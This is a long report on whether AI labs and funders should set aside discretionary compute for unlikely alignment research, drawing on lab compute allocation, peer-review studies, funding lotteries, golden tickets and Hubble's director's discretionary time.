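# Should AI Labs Reserve Discretionary Compute for Unlikely Alignment Research?

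## What a discretionary reserve is and what it would be for

A discretionary reserve is a share of a resource that an institution keeps out of its normal selection process and lets a named person or small group allocate. Observatories reserve telescope time this way, and supercomputer centres reserve machine time. Some research agencies let individual officials fund a project without sending it to the panel of experts that ordinarily scores proposals and recommends which to support. Directors and officials have used these reserves for many purposes, including backing ideas that a panel would probably have turned down.

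AI companies, and the governments and charities that fund AI safety work, could set aside compute in the same way. Compute is time on the chips that researchers use to train, run and study AI models. It is an open question whether they should set it aside for alignment research that most experts expect to fail.

### Alignment research and its need for compute

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's description of an international fund that began in 2025, warns that without advances in this research, future systems may operate in ways that people cannot fully understand or control.

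Some alignment research is mathematics or philosophy and needs almost no compute, but much of the rest is experimental. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain way of training a model teaches it to conceal its mistakes. They might train one model that way and another without the suspected cause, test both for concealment, and then repeat the experiment with larger models, because a small model may not show the behaviour at all. Every step takes compute, and the larger models can take a great deal. A university group can usually run only the small version. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, groups without industrial-scale compute can still study smaller models and efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems.

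Researchers outside the AI labs can get some funding and compute. The Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and it can add cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI or to compute, and found that AI labs ran six of them. Those six mostly provide seats and credits, which let researchers use a finished model but seldom let them train one differently. So the people who could run the larger experiments mostly work at a lab, or depend on a lab or a large funder for money and compute.

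In an older survey of AI researchers by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than compute as a limit on their choice of projects. The survey covered AI research in general, so it is weak evidence about experiments on the largest models. Still, it is a reason to consider reserving researchers' time as well as chips.

Labs often complain of being "compute constrained", by which they partly mean, according to Fortune (2026), that they lack the data-centre capacity for blue-sky research. At OpenAI, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, largely decide which projects get compute. Chen said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that every one to two months they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Projects then get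 compute according to their rank. Chen said the hardest decisions are about projects that the company "just can't fund right now".

People disagree about how unusual ideas fare under this system. Several people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that researchers working on things other than large language models often had their requests for compute refused, or got too little to test their ideas (published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). Chen rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. Neither side was talking about alignment research in particular.

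At an observatory, a committee normally allocates telescope time, and the reserve lets one person decide. At OpenAI, two senior people already decide how to allocate compute. A reserve there would have to give the choice to different people or hold the same two to a different rule. Otherwise it would reproduce the ranking.

### The amount, the decider and the rule

Any reserve has three parts: the amount held back, the person who allocates it, and the rule for what qualifies. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the Hubble Space Telescope's science, holds back up to 10 percent of observing time, and its director allocates it. STScI's *HST Cycle 33 Director's Discretionary Time Submission* limits this time to observations that astronomers could not have proposed in the last annual competition and that cannot wait for the next one.

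The rule for using a reserve probably matters more than its size, though people tend to argue about the size. The supercomputer centre at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago also set aside 10 percent for its director, according to a talk by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2023), but for preparing projects and meeting immediate needs. Its "high-risk, high-payoff" simulations go through a separate competition, as the centre explains in *Gain access to ALCF resources*. The two institutions reserve the same percentage for different purposes, and neither rule, as it stands, invites ideas that are likely to fail.

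OpenAI already has something like a reserve. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that the company builds three to five bets from each research group into its main plan and gives them large blocks of compute. He said it also gives managers "flexible pools of compute" to spend on things they believe in. He did not say how large the pools are, but he said managers may use them to adjust the allocations set above them, so a manager can spend the whole pool on more compute for the bets already in the main plan. If a pool has a set amount and someone to decide how to spend it, but no rule for what qualifies, it may do nothing for unpopular work or it may do a lot. Outsiders cannot tell which without a record of what the managers chose.

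### Four kinds of project that reserves mix together

NASA's *Science Operations* shows that a single reserve can serve several kinds of project. Hubble's directors typically award discretionary time for unpredictable events such as a new comet. Historically, they have also given large parts of it to programmes that were too big for one team, high-risk, or part of a community-wide initiative. The Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, used discretionary time. It helps to sort such projects by why the normal process fails them.

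Everyone may support an urgent project that can't wait for the panel to meet, such as observing a comet that will soon be gone. In alignment research, the equivalent might be studying a strange behaviour in a model that its developer is about to withdraw. A quicker process would solve this problem without anyone having to back an unlikely idea.

A project can also be too large for the normal competition because it would crowd out dozens of others. For example, according to STScI's *James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time*, the director committed around 500 hours on the Webb telescope to a survey of rocky planets around small stars. A working group had recommended the survey, so it was hardly an unorthodox idea.

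This report calls an unlikely project a low-prior bet, meaning one that most informed people have considered and, before it starts, expect to fail. (In probability theory, a "prior" is the probability that someone assigns before seeing the evidence.) Such a project need not be new. The economist Chiara Franzoni complains in *Funding risky research* (2023) that people confuse risk with novelty, when many risky lines of research are old and are risky precisely because they have failed so often.

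An unfashionable project is one that few people in the field would choose to work on, however likely they would judge it to succeed. Often nobody has asked them for that judgment. Franzoni (2022), in *Uncertainty and risk-taking in science*, makes a related distinction between projects with a high risk of failure and projects whose chances reviewers cannot really judge. Alignment research probably has many projects of the second kind, because most of its methods are new.

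Two stories from OpenAI show the difference, though both concern making models more capable. Chen recalls that training language models to reason step by step was once "a very unpopular bet" inside the company. He remembers colleagues objecting that the existing methods were working well, so there was no reason to invest in something else. That project was unfashionable, because his colleagues preferred another use of the resources and, in his telling, did not claim that reasoning would fail. Jerry Tworek, who led the reasoning work, later wanted to pursue models that keep learning from new data. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing architecture more promising, and the leadership refused Tworek's appeals for more computing power and staff. Tworek left in January 2026. The refusal looks more like a judgment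 that his idea was unlikely to work, or at least less likely to work than the alternative.

Neither story shows that labs should have a reserve. Reasoning models won support from senior people through the ordinary channels. Chen is also recalling a bet that paid off, and a full account would include the unpopular bets that didn't. In Tworek's case, nobody knows yet whether the refusal was a mistake.

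Some funders separate urgent work from high-risk work. The US National Science Foundation, for example, funds urgent work through RAPID grants and high-risk exploratory work through EAGER grants. Monmouth University's guide for applicants lists the limits as $300,000 over one year for RAPID and $400,000 over two for EAGER. Keeping the two separate makes a funder's record much easier to interpret. If an observatory director spends an entire reserve on comets, and spends it well, that supports having a reserve for comets but is not evidence about low-prior bets. The argument for a reserve of alignment compute has to rest on the value of funding unlikely and unfashionable research.

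### The value of an unlikely bet

The basic argument for backing a project that will probably fail is a sum. If p is the chance of success, V the value of success and c the cost, then the expected value of the bet is

p × V − c

Suppose a project needs 100,000 chip-hours and has a 5 percent chance of producing a result the lab values at 4 million chip-hours. Its expected net value is 0.05 × 4,000,000 − 100,000, or 100,000 chip-hours. A safer project that needs the same compute and has an 80 percent chance of a result valued at 200,000 chip-hours has an expected net value of 60,000, so the first project is the better use of the chips even though it will almost certainly fail.

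A low p is therefore not enough reason to reject an idea. A bet breaks even when p equals c divided by V, which is 2.5 percent in the example, so a reviewer who reports only that an idea will probably not work has left out most of the information needed for the decision. Open Philanthropy, for example, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2016 that it was open to supporting work more than 90 percent likely to fail, so long as the expected value was high enough.

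The argument can easily go wrong, because both the chance of success and V are hard to estimate. If the true chance in the example is 2 percent rather than 5, the bet loses 20,000 chip-hours on average, and probably no one can tell a 2 percent research idea from a 5 percent one. An enthusiast can also justify nearly any project by imagining a large enough V, which is tempting in alignment, where success may mean averting a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's 2016 essay *Hits-Based Giving* says that its own models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer options even where a riskier one looks better on paper. It also acknowledges possible survivorship bias in its historical examples, such as the research behind the contraceptive pill, since many failed projects may have gone unrecorded.

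The formula also leaves things out. A failed project can still be useful if its authors write up why it failed, which strengthens the case for the bet. It can also do harm, for instance by persuading a lab that an unsafe model is safe. The comparison also has to include what the same chips would have produced elsewhere. When the stock of compute is fixed, a low-prior bet should have a higher expected value than the project it displaces, not just a positive one.

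Chance also makes the results hard to interpret. A manager who funds twenty independent projects, each with a 5 percent chance of success, should expect one to succeed on average. But the probability that all twenty fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Critics would then have a reasonable-looking case for closing the reserve, even if it had chosen its projects well.

### A reserve is not a larger budget

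Most public argument about alignment and compute concerns how much alignment should get in total. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to alignment, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan (2026) also considers the total in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models a lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Gan asks which of the other two uses should be cut to give safety more. The model treats all safety research as adding to a single stock of knowledge, so it does not cover the choice among research directions.

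A reserve is a share of the alignment budget, whatever the budget's size. If a lab gave safety Gan's 5 percent of its compute and, like Hubble, reserved a tenth of that, the reserve would be half a percent of the lab's compute. If the lab quadrupled its safety budget but spent all the additional compute on directions its leaders already favour, unpopular ideas would get no more compute than before. The lab could also start a reserve without increasing the budget, by taking compute from its better-regarded alignment projects.

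The case for a reserve depends partly on the size of the alignment budget. When the budget is very small, each hour of compute in the reserve is taken from work that most experts consider the best available, so spending it on an unlikely idea is harder to justify. As the budget grows, the strongest projects in the favoured directions are already funded, and the reserve displaces weaker ones. Someone who thinks that labs spend far too little on alignment could therefore sensibly oppose a reserve now and support one once the budget has grown.

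To judge whether a reserve is worthwhile, we need to know whether it supported work that the normal process would have refused, and whether that work produced useful results. The older schemes are the main place to look for evidence. Their successes alone are not enough, because a good project might have won support anyway. It would help to compare the projects they supported with similar ones that received support in the ordinary way, and to have some record of what the ordinary process turned down. Such records are often missing. Seven of the ten academic access programmes that Lavinda examined reported no measure of use or results.

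## Do review committees turn down unusual research?

The case for a reserve assumes that review panels score unusual proposals lower than ordinary ones, and that some of the unusual proposals they reject deserved funding. Researchers have tested the first claim fairly often, with mixed results. The second is much harder to test, because a project that nobody funds usually produces nothing to measure. Most of the evidence comes from medical research, so applying it to alignment takes some guesswork.

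### A randomised test of reviewers

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports what is probably the best experiment on this question. It used a real competition at an American medical school for research ideas about endocrine disease, which drew 150 short proposals. Each of 142 accomplished researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals and did not discuss them with one another, so neither reputation nor group pressure can explain their scores.

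To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues calculated what fraction of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The reviewers seem to have liked new ideas up to a point. At the low end, a little more novelty raised scores, and the penalty for novelty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, which fits this pattern badly, put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel one, other things being equal.

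The experiment randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, so it gives good causal evidence for its other main finding, that reviewers scored proposals close to their own expertise about a point lower. Its evidence on novelty is weaker, because novelty can't be randomly assigned. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as length, but they could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average.

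They suspect that reviewers misjudged the novel proposals, partly because scores for those proposals varied no more than scores for the rest. They argue that if the prospects of novel work vary more, accurate scores should too. This is suggestive at best, because two projects can have the same expected value but very different ranges of possible outcomes, and a reviewer who must give a single number can't record the difference.

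### Risk and novelty in real funding decisions

Larger datasets from working funders give a messier picture. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports much of American medical research through a standard grant called the R01, which a scientist can apply to renew when it runs out. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 cycles of these grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk-taking in four ways, using the papers that each grant produced:

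- how far apart the most and least successful papers were in citations
- how much the papers disrupted earlier work instead of building on it
- how far the scientist had moved from their own previous research
- how far the topics stood apart from what others in the field were studying

On every measure, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal less often than the safest tenth. The gap ranged from 4 percentage points on the measure of standing apart to 11 on the measure of disruption, and the larger gap is about a quarter of the renewal rate. The true penalty may be larger, because scientists who expect panels to dislike risk may never propose their riskiest ideas.

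In the same data, however, novel research was more likely to be renewed, and the reward for novelty was about as large as the penalty for risk. This is hard to reconcile with the medical school experiment. One possible reason is that renewal panels judge researchers who already have a grant and some results. Azoulay and Greenblatt say the result supports their view that novelty and risk should not be conflated.

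Evidence from other funders is also mixed. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024) examined applications to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, including rejected ones, and found no statistical link between a proposal's novelty and its success. But *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* found that European Research Council applicants with a history of novel work were less likely to win a grant. This held even for applicants who had written one of the most cited papers in their field.

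Reviewers seem to dislike risk more consistently than they dislike novelty. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, gave experienced reviewers mock comments on a proposal and varied the risks and weaknesses the comments described. The risks predicted reviewers' scores better than the strengths did.

A panel may be right to mark down risky projects, so the harder question is whether it marks them down too much. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at how grants performed after renewal. If panels hold risky projects to a higher standard, the risky projects that get through should do better than the safe ones. Patents cited the papers from riskier renewed grants more often on all four measures of risk, although the result for one measure reversed once they controlled for the grant's earlier productivity.

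This is some evidence that the penalty is excessive, but the test compares the average risky renewal with the average safe one, and only the grants that barely passed show what standard the panel applied. A few very successful projects could raise the average for risky renewals even if the panel had set the standard correctly.

### What becomes of novel papers

Panels would be right to avoid very novel research if it did badly even when funded. Jian Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, checked how it fares using about a million papers from 2001, across all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals had little in common. Only 11 percent of papers met this test. They called the top-scoring 1 percent in each field highly novel and followed their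 citations for 14 years.

Highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of ending up among the most cited 1 percent in their field. If a comparable ordinary paper has a 1 percent chance of reaching that group, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.4 percent, so nearly all highly novel papers still don't reach it.

Highly novel papers were also less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in the first three years after publication. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. A funder who counts citations after two years could therefore wrongly conclude that some of its unusual projects had failed.

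These results cover only research that was finished and published, so they don't show how the rejected ideas would have done. If panels approved only the strongest novel proposals, published novel papers would look good because the panels had been strict.

### How well panel scores predict results

There is good evidence that panels can recognise strong work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) summarises an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. The analysis controlled for applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, so reviewers were not just rewarding famous names. Scores predicted the rarest successes especially well. A score one standard deviation worse was associated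 with about 22 percent fewer papers in the most cited 0.1 percent, which is evidence against the view that panels can pick solid work but can't recognise breakthroughs.

The analysis has a large gap because it covers only grants that NIH funded. A reanalysis described in the same 2025 article found that the predictive power came almost entirely from the top 2 percent of scores. Between 2 and 20 percent, scores barely predicted later productivity. NIH usually sets its funding cutoff somewhere between 10 and 20 percent, so it is deciding which applications to fund in the range where its scores are least useful.

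Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, recounts how US stimulus money briefly let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute support 165 grants that had narrowly missed its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the cutoff. This doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, but it suggests that a narrow rejection is weak evidence against a proposal.

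Disagreement among reviewers helps explain why committees turn down unusual research. Haining Wang cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, which estimated that 59 percent of them would sometimes have been turned down if the funder had picked different reviewers.

### What averaging does to a divisive proposal

Most panels average their members' scores. Suppose three reviewers score proposals out of 10 and the funder supports anything that averages at least 6.5. A proposal that gets 7, 7 and 7 is funded, but one that gets 10, 6 and 3 averages 6.3 and is rejected, even though one reviewer thought it was outstanding. In one Swiss competition, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer's vote above the funding line.

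Whether this is a flaw depends on why reviewers disagree. Suppose each score is the proposal's true quality plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The average of n scores then has an error of

σ / √n

so four reviewers halve the error of one. In that case a lone enthusiast is probably just the reviewer with the largest error in the proposal's favour, and the funder should ignore them. But if one reviewer understands an idea that the others have misread, averaging throws away the most useful opinion on the panel.

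Scientists seem to see some value in disagreement among reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked a large sample of scientists to choose between proposals with different sets of scores, and they typically preferred those that divided reviewers. Carson and colleagues estimate that following the preferences of expert scientists would change about 10 percent of NIH's marginal decisions. The experiment measured what scientists would like to fund, not how well divisive projects turn out.

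Haining Wang tested the second point with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. Researchers can often publish rejected papers elsewhere, so it is possible to see how those papers did. Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, ranked them by different rules, and asked which rule would have picked the papers with the most citations two years later if the conference had accepted 10 percent more.

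Ranking the rejected papers by average score worked best. The papers it picked averaged 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those picked for having one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, a method that worked about as well as picking at random. Wang also matched 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. That reviewer's support made no clear difference to later citations.

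This is the evidence closest to alignment research, much of which appears at similar conferences, and it counts against trusting a lone enthusiast. There are still good reasons not to treat it as decisive. Wang could find no citation record for about three in ten of the rejected papers. The main test stopped at two years and a second at three, and Jian Wang and colleagues found highly novel papers at a disadvantage over that period. The main test also compared average citations, but the reason to back a divisive idea is the occasional very large success. Finally, reviewers give up nothing by giving a high score, and might choose more carefully if they could rescue only one proposal a year.

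### Partial lotteries

Some funders have responded to these doubts by adopting partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove proposals below a quality threshold and the funder draws winners at random from the rest.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to allocate grants by lottery, in its Explorer Grant scheme. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed the applicants, who favoured the lottery by roughly two to one. That is useful to a funder worried that applicants would object, but it isn't evidence about the research itself.

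In 2022, the British Academy introduced a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000 each. It said it wanted to reduce the burden on assessors and make the process simpler, more transparent and less open to unconscious bias. Interim results in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) show many more scholars from ethnic minorities applying and winning. The academy's chief executive also reported that unsuccessful applicants accepted the decision more readily. These results don't show whether the lottery led to better or more unusual research.

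Germany's Volkswagen Foundation measured the research output of its Experiment! scheme, which funded daring ideas in science and engineering. According to *To fund or not to fund?*, a jury read anonymous applications, rejected the weak ones and chose its favourites. The remaining good applications entered a lottery. The lottery winners form only a rough comparison group, because they were the jury's runners-up. The foundation's evaluation found no difference between the jury's choices and the lottery winners in standard measures such as publications and patent applications, according to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (2026). It also found more women and early-career researchers among the grantees.

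So the jury's favourites did no better than proposals it had judged good enough. That fits the NIH evidence that panels can't reliably rank proposals near the funding cutoff. But publications and patents are poor measures of a breakthrough, and a scheme like this would need to fund a great many projects before anyone could detect a difference in an outcome as rare as one project in fifty.

A partial lottery also helps unusual research less than its supporters sometimes hope, because a proposal enters the draw only after reviewers agree that it is sound. Reviewers may therefore exclude an idea that most of them expect to fail.

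### Golden tickets

A golden ticket is meant to address that problem by letting one reviewer secure funding for a proposal whatever the others think. The best-known example is the Villum Experiment, which the Danish foundation Villum Fonden set up for ideas that might seem "too risky and even naive at first glance" (Villum Fonden, *Villum Experiment 2025*). Three reviewers rate each anonymous application independently. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, each of the 21 panel members can cast one "decisive vote". The foundation tries to fund every application that gets one.

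Reviewers do use these votes. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that golden tickets accounted for 31 percent of the grants in one earlier round. The scheme is therefore a fairly large discretionary reserve, split among many people.

Much less is known about the results of the research that golden tickets funded. In a survey reported by the Niels Bohr Institute in 2019, recipients said they could never have tested their ideas without their grants. They may well be right, but grantees have a reason to speak well of a scheme that funded them, and the survey covered everyone in the programme, not just those who owed their grant to a single reviewer. According to Haining Wang, the published research on golden tickets relies on interviews and surveys about grantees' perceptions of risk. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the projects that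 golden tickets rescued and similar ones that won on their average scores, although Villum Fonden has run the scheme since 2017 and should have the records to make one.

The US National Science Foundation's 2027 budget request proposes trials of golden tickets. For now, the closest evidence on results comes from ARPA-E, a US energy-research agency. Its managers favoured proposals that divided reviewers, and this did not clearly reduce short-term performance.

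### From biased scores to good rejected ideas

Review panels probably penalise risk, and they may penalise extreme novelty, but neither would show that the ideas they reject are good. Suppose a panel turns down 100 very unusual proposals, five of which a perfectly fair panel would have funded. The field loses five good projects to bias. But someone who picks from the rejected proposals at random will fund, on average, 19 weak projects for every good one, so each success must be worth more than 20 times the cost of a project to justify the spending. A reserve does better than random selection only if the person in charge can tell which rejected proposals are promising.

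Most of the encouraging evidence also concerns near misses, such as the stimulus grants and the Volkswagen lottery winners, which reviewers had judged nearly as good as the proposals they selected. Research that seems unlikely to succeed would often rank much lower. The evidence suggests that a lab would lose little by using its reserve to fund the next few proposals on the list, but it would mostly be supporting more of the kind of work the panel already liked.

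About 1 percent of the grants in the large NIH analysis had scores in the bottom half of all applications, but the agency funded them as exceptions. They attracted more citations than their scores would have predicted. This suggests that officials who overrule a panel rarely, and for a reason, can sometimes spot what it missed. It is impossible to say how much of this was skill without results for the thousands of poorly scored proposals that those officials passed over.

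## Director's discretionary time at telescopes

Director's discretionary time (DDT) is observing time that a telescope director may award outside the annual competition. Directors have used it to bypass review panels for more than thirty years, occasionally on a very large scale. Observatories track the papers that come out of their data, so the record for DDT is better than for most discretionary reserves, though it has some large gaps.

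### The rules

In a typical year, astronomers ask for five or six times as much observing time as Hubble has. According to NASA, panels of specialists rank the proposals, a committee of the panels' chairs turns the rankings into a programme for the year, and the director of STScI makes the final decision. The director also has 10 percent of the telescope's time to allocate separately, and astronomers can apply for a share of it at any time of year.

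The director of ALMA, an array of 66 radio antennas in Chile's Atacama Desert, can award up to 5 percent of observing time. *ALMA Publication Statistics* (Stoehr, Díaz Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual competition now offers 4,300 hours. Five percent of that would be about 215 hours.

Most discretionary awards on Hubble and Webb are small ones for comets and other sudden events, but directors can also start large programmes of their own, which STScI calls strategic. *30 Years of Strategic Director’s Discretionary Time (DDT) Programs* (Reid, 2026) traces their history. NASA's policy explicitly allows high-risk work, and strategic programmes don't have to be urgent, so any tests of improbable ideas are most likely to be among them.

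Reid argues that committees tend to make cautious choices, whereas a director can take a risk and accept the blame if it goes badly. Robert Williams, who directed STScI in the mid-1990s, writes in *Hubble Telescope 30 Years in Orbit* (2020) that panels also try to fit in as many proposals as they can, which disadvantages proposals that need a lot of time.

### The Hubble Deep Field

In December 1995, Williams used his discretionary time to point Hubble at an apparently blank patch of sky near the Big Dipper for ten days. This observation, the Hubble Deep Field, took 150 orbits of the Earth, each lasting about an hour and a half. As of a year earlier, Hubble's longest observation by far had taken 32 orbits.

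Williams, Blacker and colleagues deliberately chose a blank field because they wanted a typical piece of the distant universe. *The Hubble Deep Field* describes how they started with about 20 candidate regions and ruled out those with bright sources or known nearby clusters of galaxies. Pointing the telescope at a known cluster would certainly have revealed galaxies, but perhaps unusual ones.

John Bahcall and Lyman Spitzer, the two great champions of Hubble, opposed the plan, Williams recalled in Kavli IPMU News' *Round Table Talk* (2016). Bahcall came down from Princeton twice to try to talk him out of it. Spitzer was more diplomatic and kept asking him in council meetings whether he was sure he wanted to do this.

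They had good reasons. Bahcall and two colleagues had simulated Hubble's longest exposures in *What the longest exposures from the Hubble Space Telescope will reveal* (1990), and had concluded that the telescope was unlikely to reveal a new population of galaxies. The difficulty is that the expansion of the universe dims distant galaxies very quickly. The brightness of each patch of a galaxy's image falls in proportion to

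1 / (1 + z)^4

where z is the redshift, the fraction by which expansion has stretched the galaxy's light on its way here. At a redshift of 3, a galaxy looks 4^4, or 256, times fainter, patch for patch, than the same galaxy would nearby. Ten days of exposure might therefore have shown little that telescopes on the ground had not already seen.

Critics also pointed out that the same 150 orbits could support programmes that the panels had approved and that would probably produce results. Hubble had cost about $3 billion and had launched with a flawed mirror, which astronauts corrected only in 1993. Drake (2015) writes in *When Hubble Stared at Nothing for 100 Hours* that another failure would have been a public relations nightmare. Bahcall's simulations concerned the project's chance of success. The project would displace other programmes whether or not it succeeded, and an empty image would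 also have damaged Hubble's reputation.

Williams had newer evidence than the simulations. Mark Dickinson, a young researcher at STScI, had won those 32 orbits in 1994 through the ordinary competition and used them to photograph a cluster of galaxies at a redshift of 1.2. His image showed dozens of galaxies in clear detail, nearly all irregular in shape. People at the institute discussed it for weeks, and it convinced Williams that Hubble could study distant galaxies. He and his colleagues chose 150 orbits because they calculated that the signal-to-noise ratio for faint objects would grow in proportion to exposure time up to about that point, and only in proportion to its square root after that. Williams was ready to resign if the result was bad enough.

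Accounts differ on how far other astronomers had backed Williams. In the original Hubble Deep Field paper, Williams and colleagues wrote that a special advisory committee had recommended deep images of one typical field through several filters, and Reid also says that a committee endorsed the project. But Ellis, who sat on that committee, wrote in *The Hubble Deep Field* that "we hardly prescribed HDF at that meeting". His notes from 31 March 1995 record much disagreement about how many fields to observe, where to point the telescope and how many filters to use. He couldn't recall anyone arguing for more than two filters, but the Deep Field used four.

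Williams later gave a similar account to Kavli IPMU News. He said he had hoped for a consensus, but half the committee wanted a field with a known target and the other half wanted a blank one. The next day he met with some of the institute's younger scientists, and they designed the programme themselves. The committee probably supported a very long exposure and left most of the details to him.

The image contained roughly 3,000 galaxies, some of them about 12 billion years old. The pessimistic forecast failed because many of the distant galaxies were small, lumpy and irregular, unlike the spirals nearby. Bahcall and his colleagues had made an exception in case distant galaxies were smaller, since a smaller galaxy concentrates its light and is easier for Hubble to detect. Steven Beckwith, a later director of STScI, said in Astronomy's *Hubble's champion* (2005) that the galaxies were indeed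 more compact, and that the people who predicted a dull image were "dead wrong".

Williams thinks the most important result was a method for getting a galaxy's rough redshift from its brightness through four filters. Astronomers normally measure redshift by splitting a galaxy's light into a spectrum, which takes a lot of telescope time and is impossible for the faintest galaxies. The filter method works because hydrogen absorbs ultraviolet light below a certain wavelength, and the expansion of the universe shifts that cutoff towards the red. A very distant galaxy therefore disappears from images taken through the bluest filter but still shows up in the others.

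The method for estimating the galaxies' distances was decades old, and not everyone trusted it. Ellis remembers a conference in Erice where believers in the method had separate dining arrangements. Williams had arranged for astronomers at the Keck telescope in Hawaii to take spectra of the brighter galaxies in the field, eventually about 130 of them, and researchers used these to calibrate the method. They could then estimate distances for the rest of the galaxies in the image and begin to chart how quickly the universe had formed stars at different times.

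Ellis wrote that he could hardly remember a single observation that had influenced the subject as quickly as the Hubble Deep Field. He also pointed out that ground-based telescopes had taken images almost as deep, and that many of the main findings also drew on other work. He attributed the Deep Field's success mostly to Hubble's sharpness and the choice of four filters, and partly to the data being freely available. Williams had waived the usual year of private access, and STScI released the processed images within six weeks. *The Hubble Deep Fields* reports that many other groups then published their own follow-up data.

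The Deep Field seems to have been more a divisive project than a low-prior bet that nearly everyone expected to fail. Nobody polled astronomers beforehand, but Williams recalls support as well as criticism. Dickinson's image, which an ordinary panel had approved, had already removed some of the risk. Even so, a committee would probably have rejected the Deep Field for its size alone.

### A supernova proposal that the panel rejected

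No panel reviewed the Deep Field, so we can't know how it would have scored. But a panel did review a proposal to observe distant supernovae, and Williams gave an unusually full account of what happened to it.

Saul Perlmutter's team wanted 23 orbits to study a type of exploding star whose true brightness astronomers can work out. Comparing that with the star's apparent brightness gives its distance, and its redshift shows how much the universe has expanded since the light left. With enough of these stars, a team can tell whether the expansion has slowed. In late 1995 the panel gave the proposal good marks, but astronomers had requested about seven times as much time as was available, and the proposal fell below the cutoff.

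Perlmutter then asked for discretionary time. Williams had an informal policy of not granting it to proposals that had just lost in the competition, but he invited Perlmutter to apply. He read the proposal alongside the panel's criticisms and turned it down.

Williams changed his mind in May 1996, after a symposium at STScI drew a lot of enthusiasm for using Hubble in this way. He offered Perlmutter's team and a rival team 28 orbits each. Robert Kirshner, a member of the rival team who had also thought the Deep Field was a bad idea, told Williams that ground-based telescopes were good enough and that Hubble was better used for other work. Kirshner changed his mind within weeks. Both teams expected to measure how much the expansion of the universe was slowing, but they found that it was speeding up, a discovery that later won a Nobel Prize.

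Some of Perlmutter's team still resent the director for bringing in competitors. But Nao Suzuki, a member of that team, told Kavli IPMU News that the chair of the Nobel committee had said the committee believed the result because two independent teams had reached it. An ordinary panel short of telescope time might well have considered the second team a luxury.

This is the best-documented case of a director rescuing a rejected proposal, but the risk was fairly small. The panel had liked the idea, and by the time Williams backed it, so did many of the experts at the symposium. The award may also have saved little time. Williams estimated that waiting for the next competition would have delayed the observations by a year and a half, but a shuttle mission held up the discretionary observations until May 1997, so by his figures the award brought them forward by only about six months. The observations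 gave both teams promising early results, which helped them win generous amounts of time from the panels in later years.

Williams initially said no as well, which weakens the case that a single decision-maker will see what a committee misses. His advantage was that he still had telescope time to allocate in May, so he could change his mind and act without waiting for the next annual round.

### How directors choose large programmes now

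STScI has since made the process more formal. According to Reid, an idea may come from a call to the community or from informal conversations with the institute's researchers. The director then usually appoints a working group of American and international scientists, who consult their colleagues and publish a report. The director decides whether to go ahead, and STScI staff plan the observations and prepare the data.

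Nobody gets a period of private access to the results. Staff who work on a programme may not use its data or new software for their own research until everyone else can. For at least the first year they also may not lead research projects on the archived data or receive grants for them. These rules address the worry that a director could use discretionary time to give the institute's own scientists a head start.

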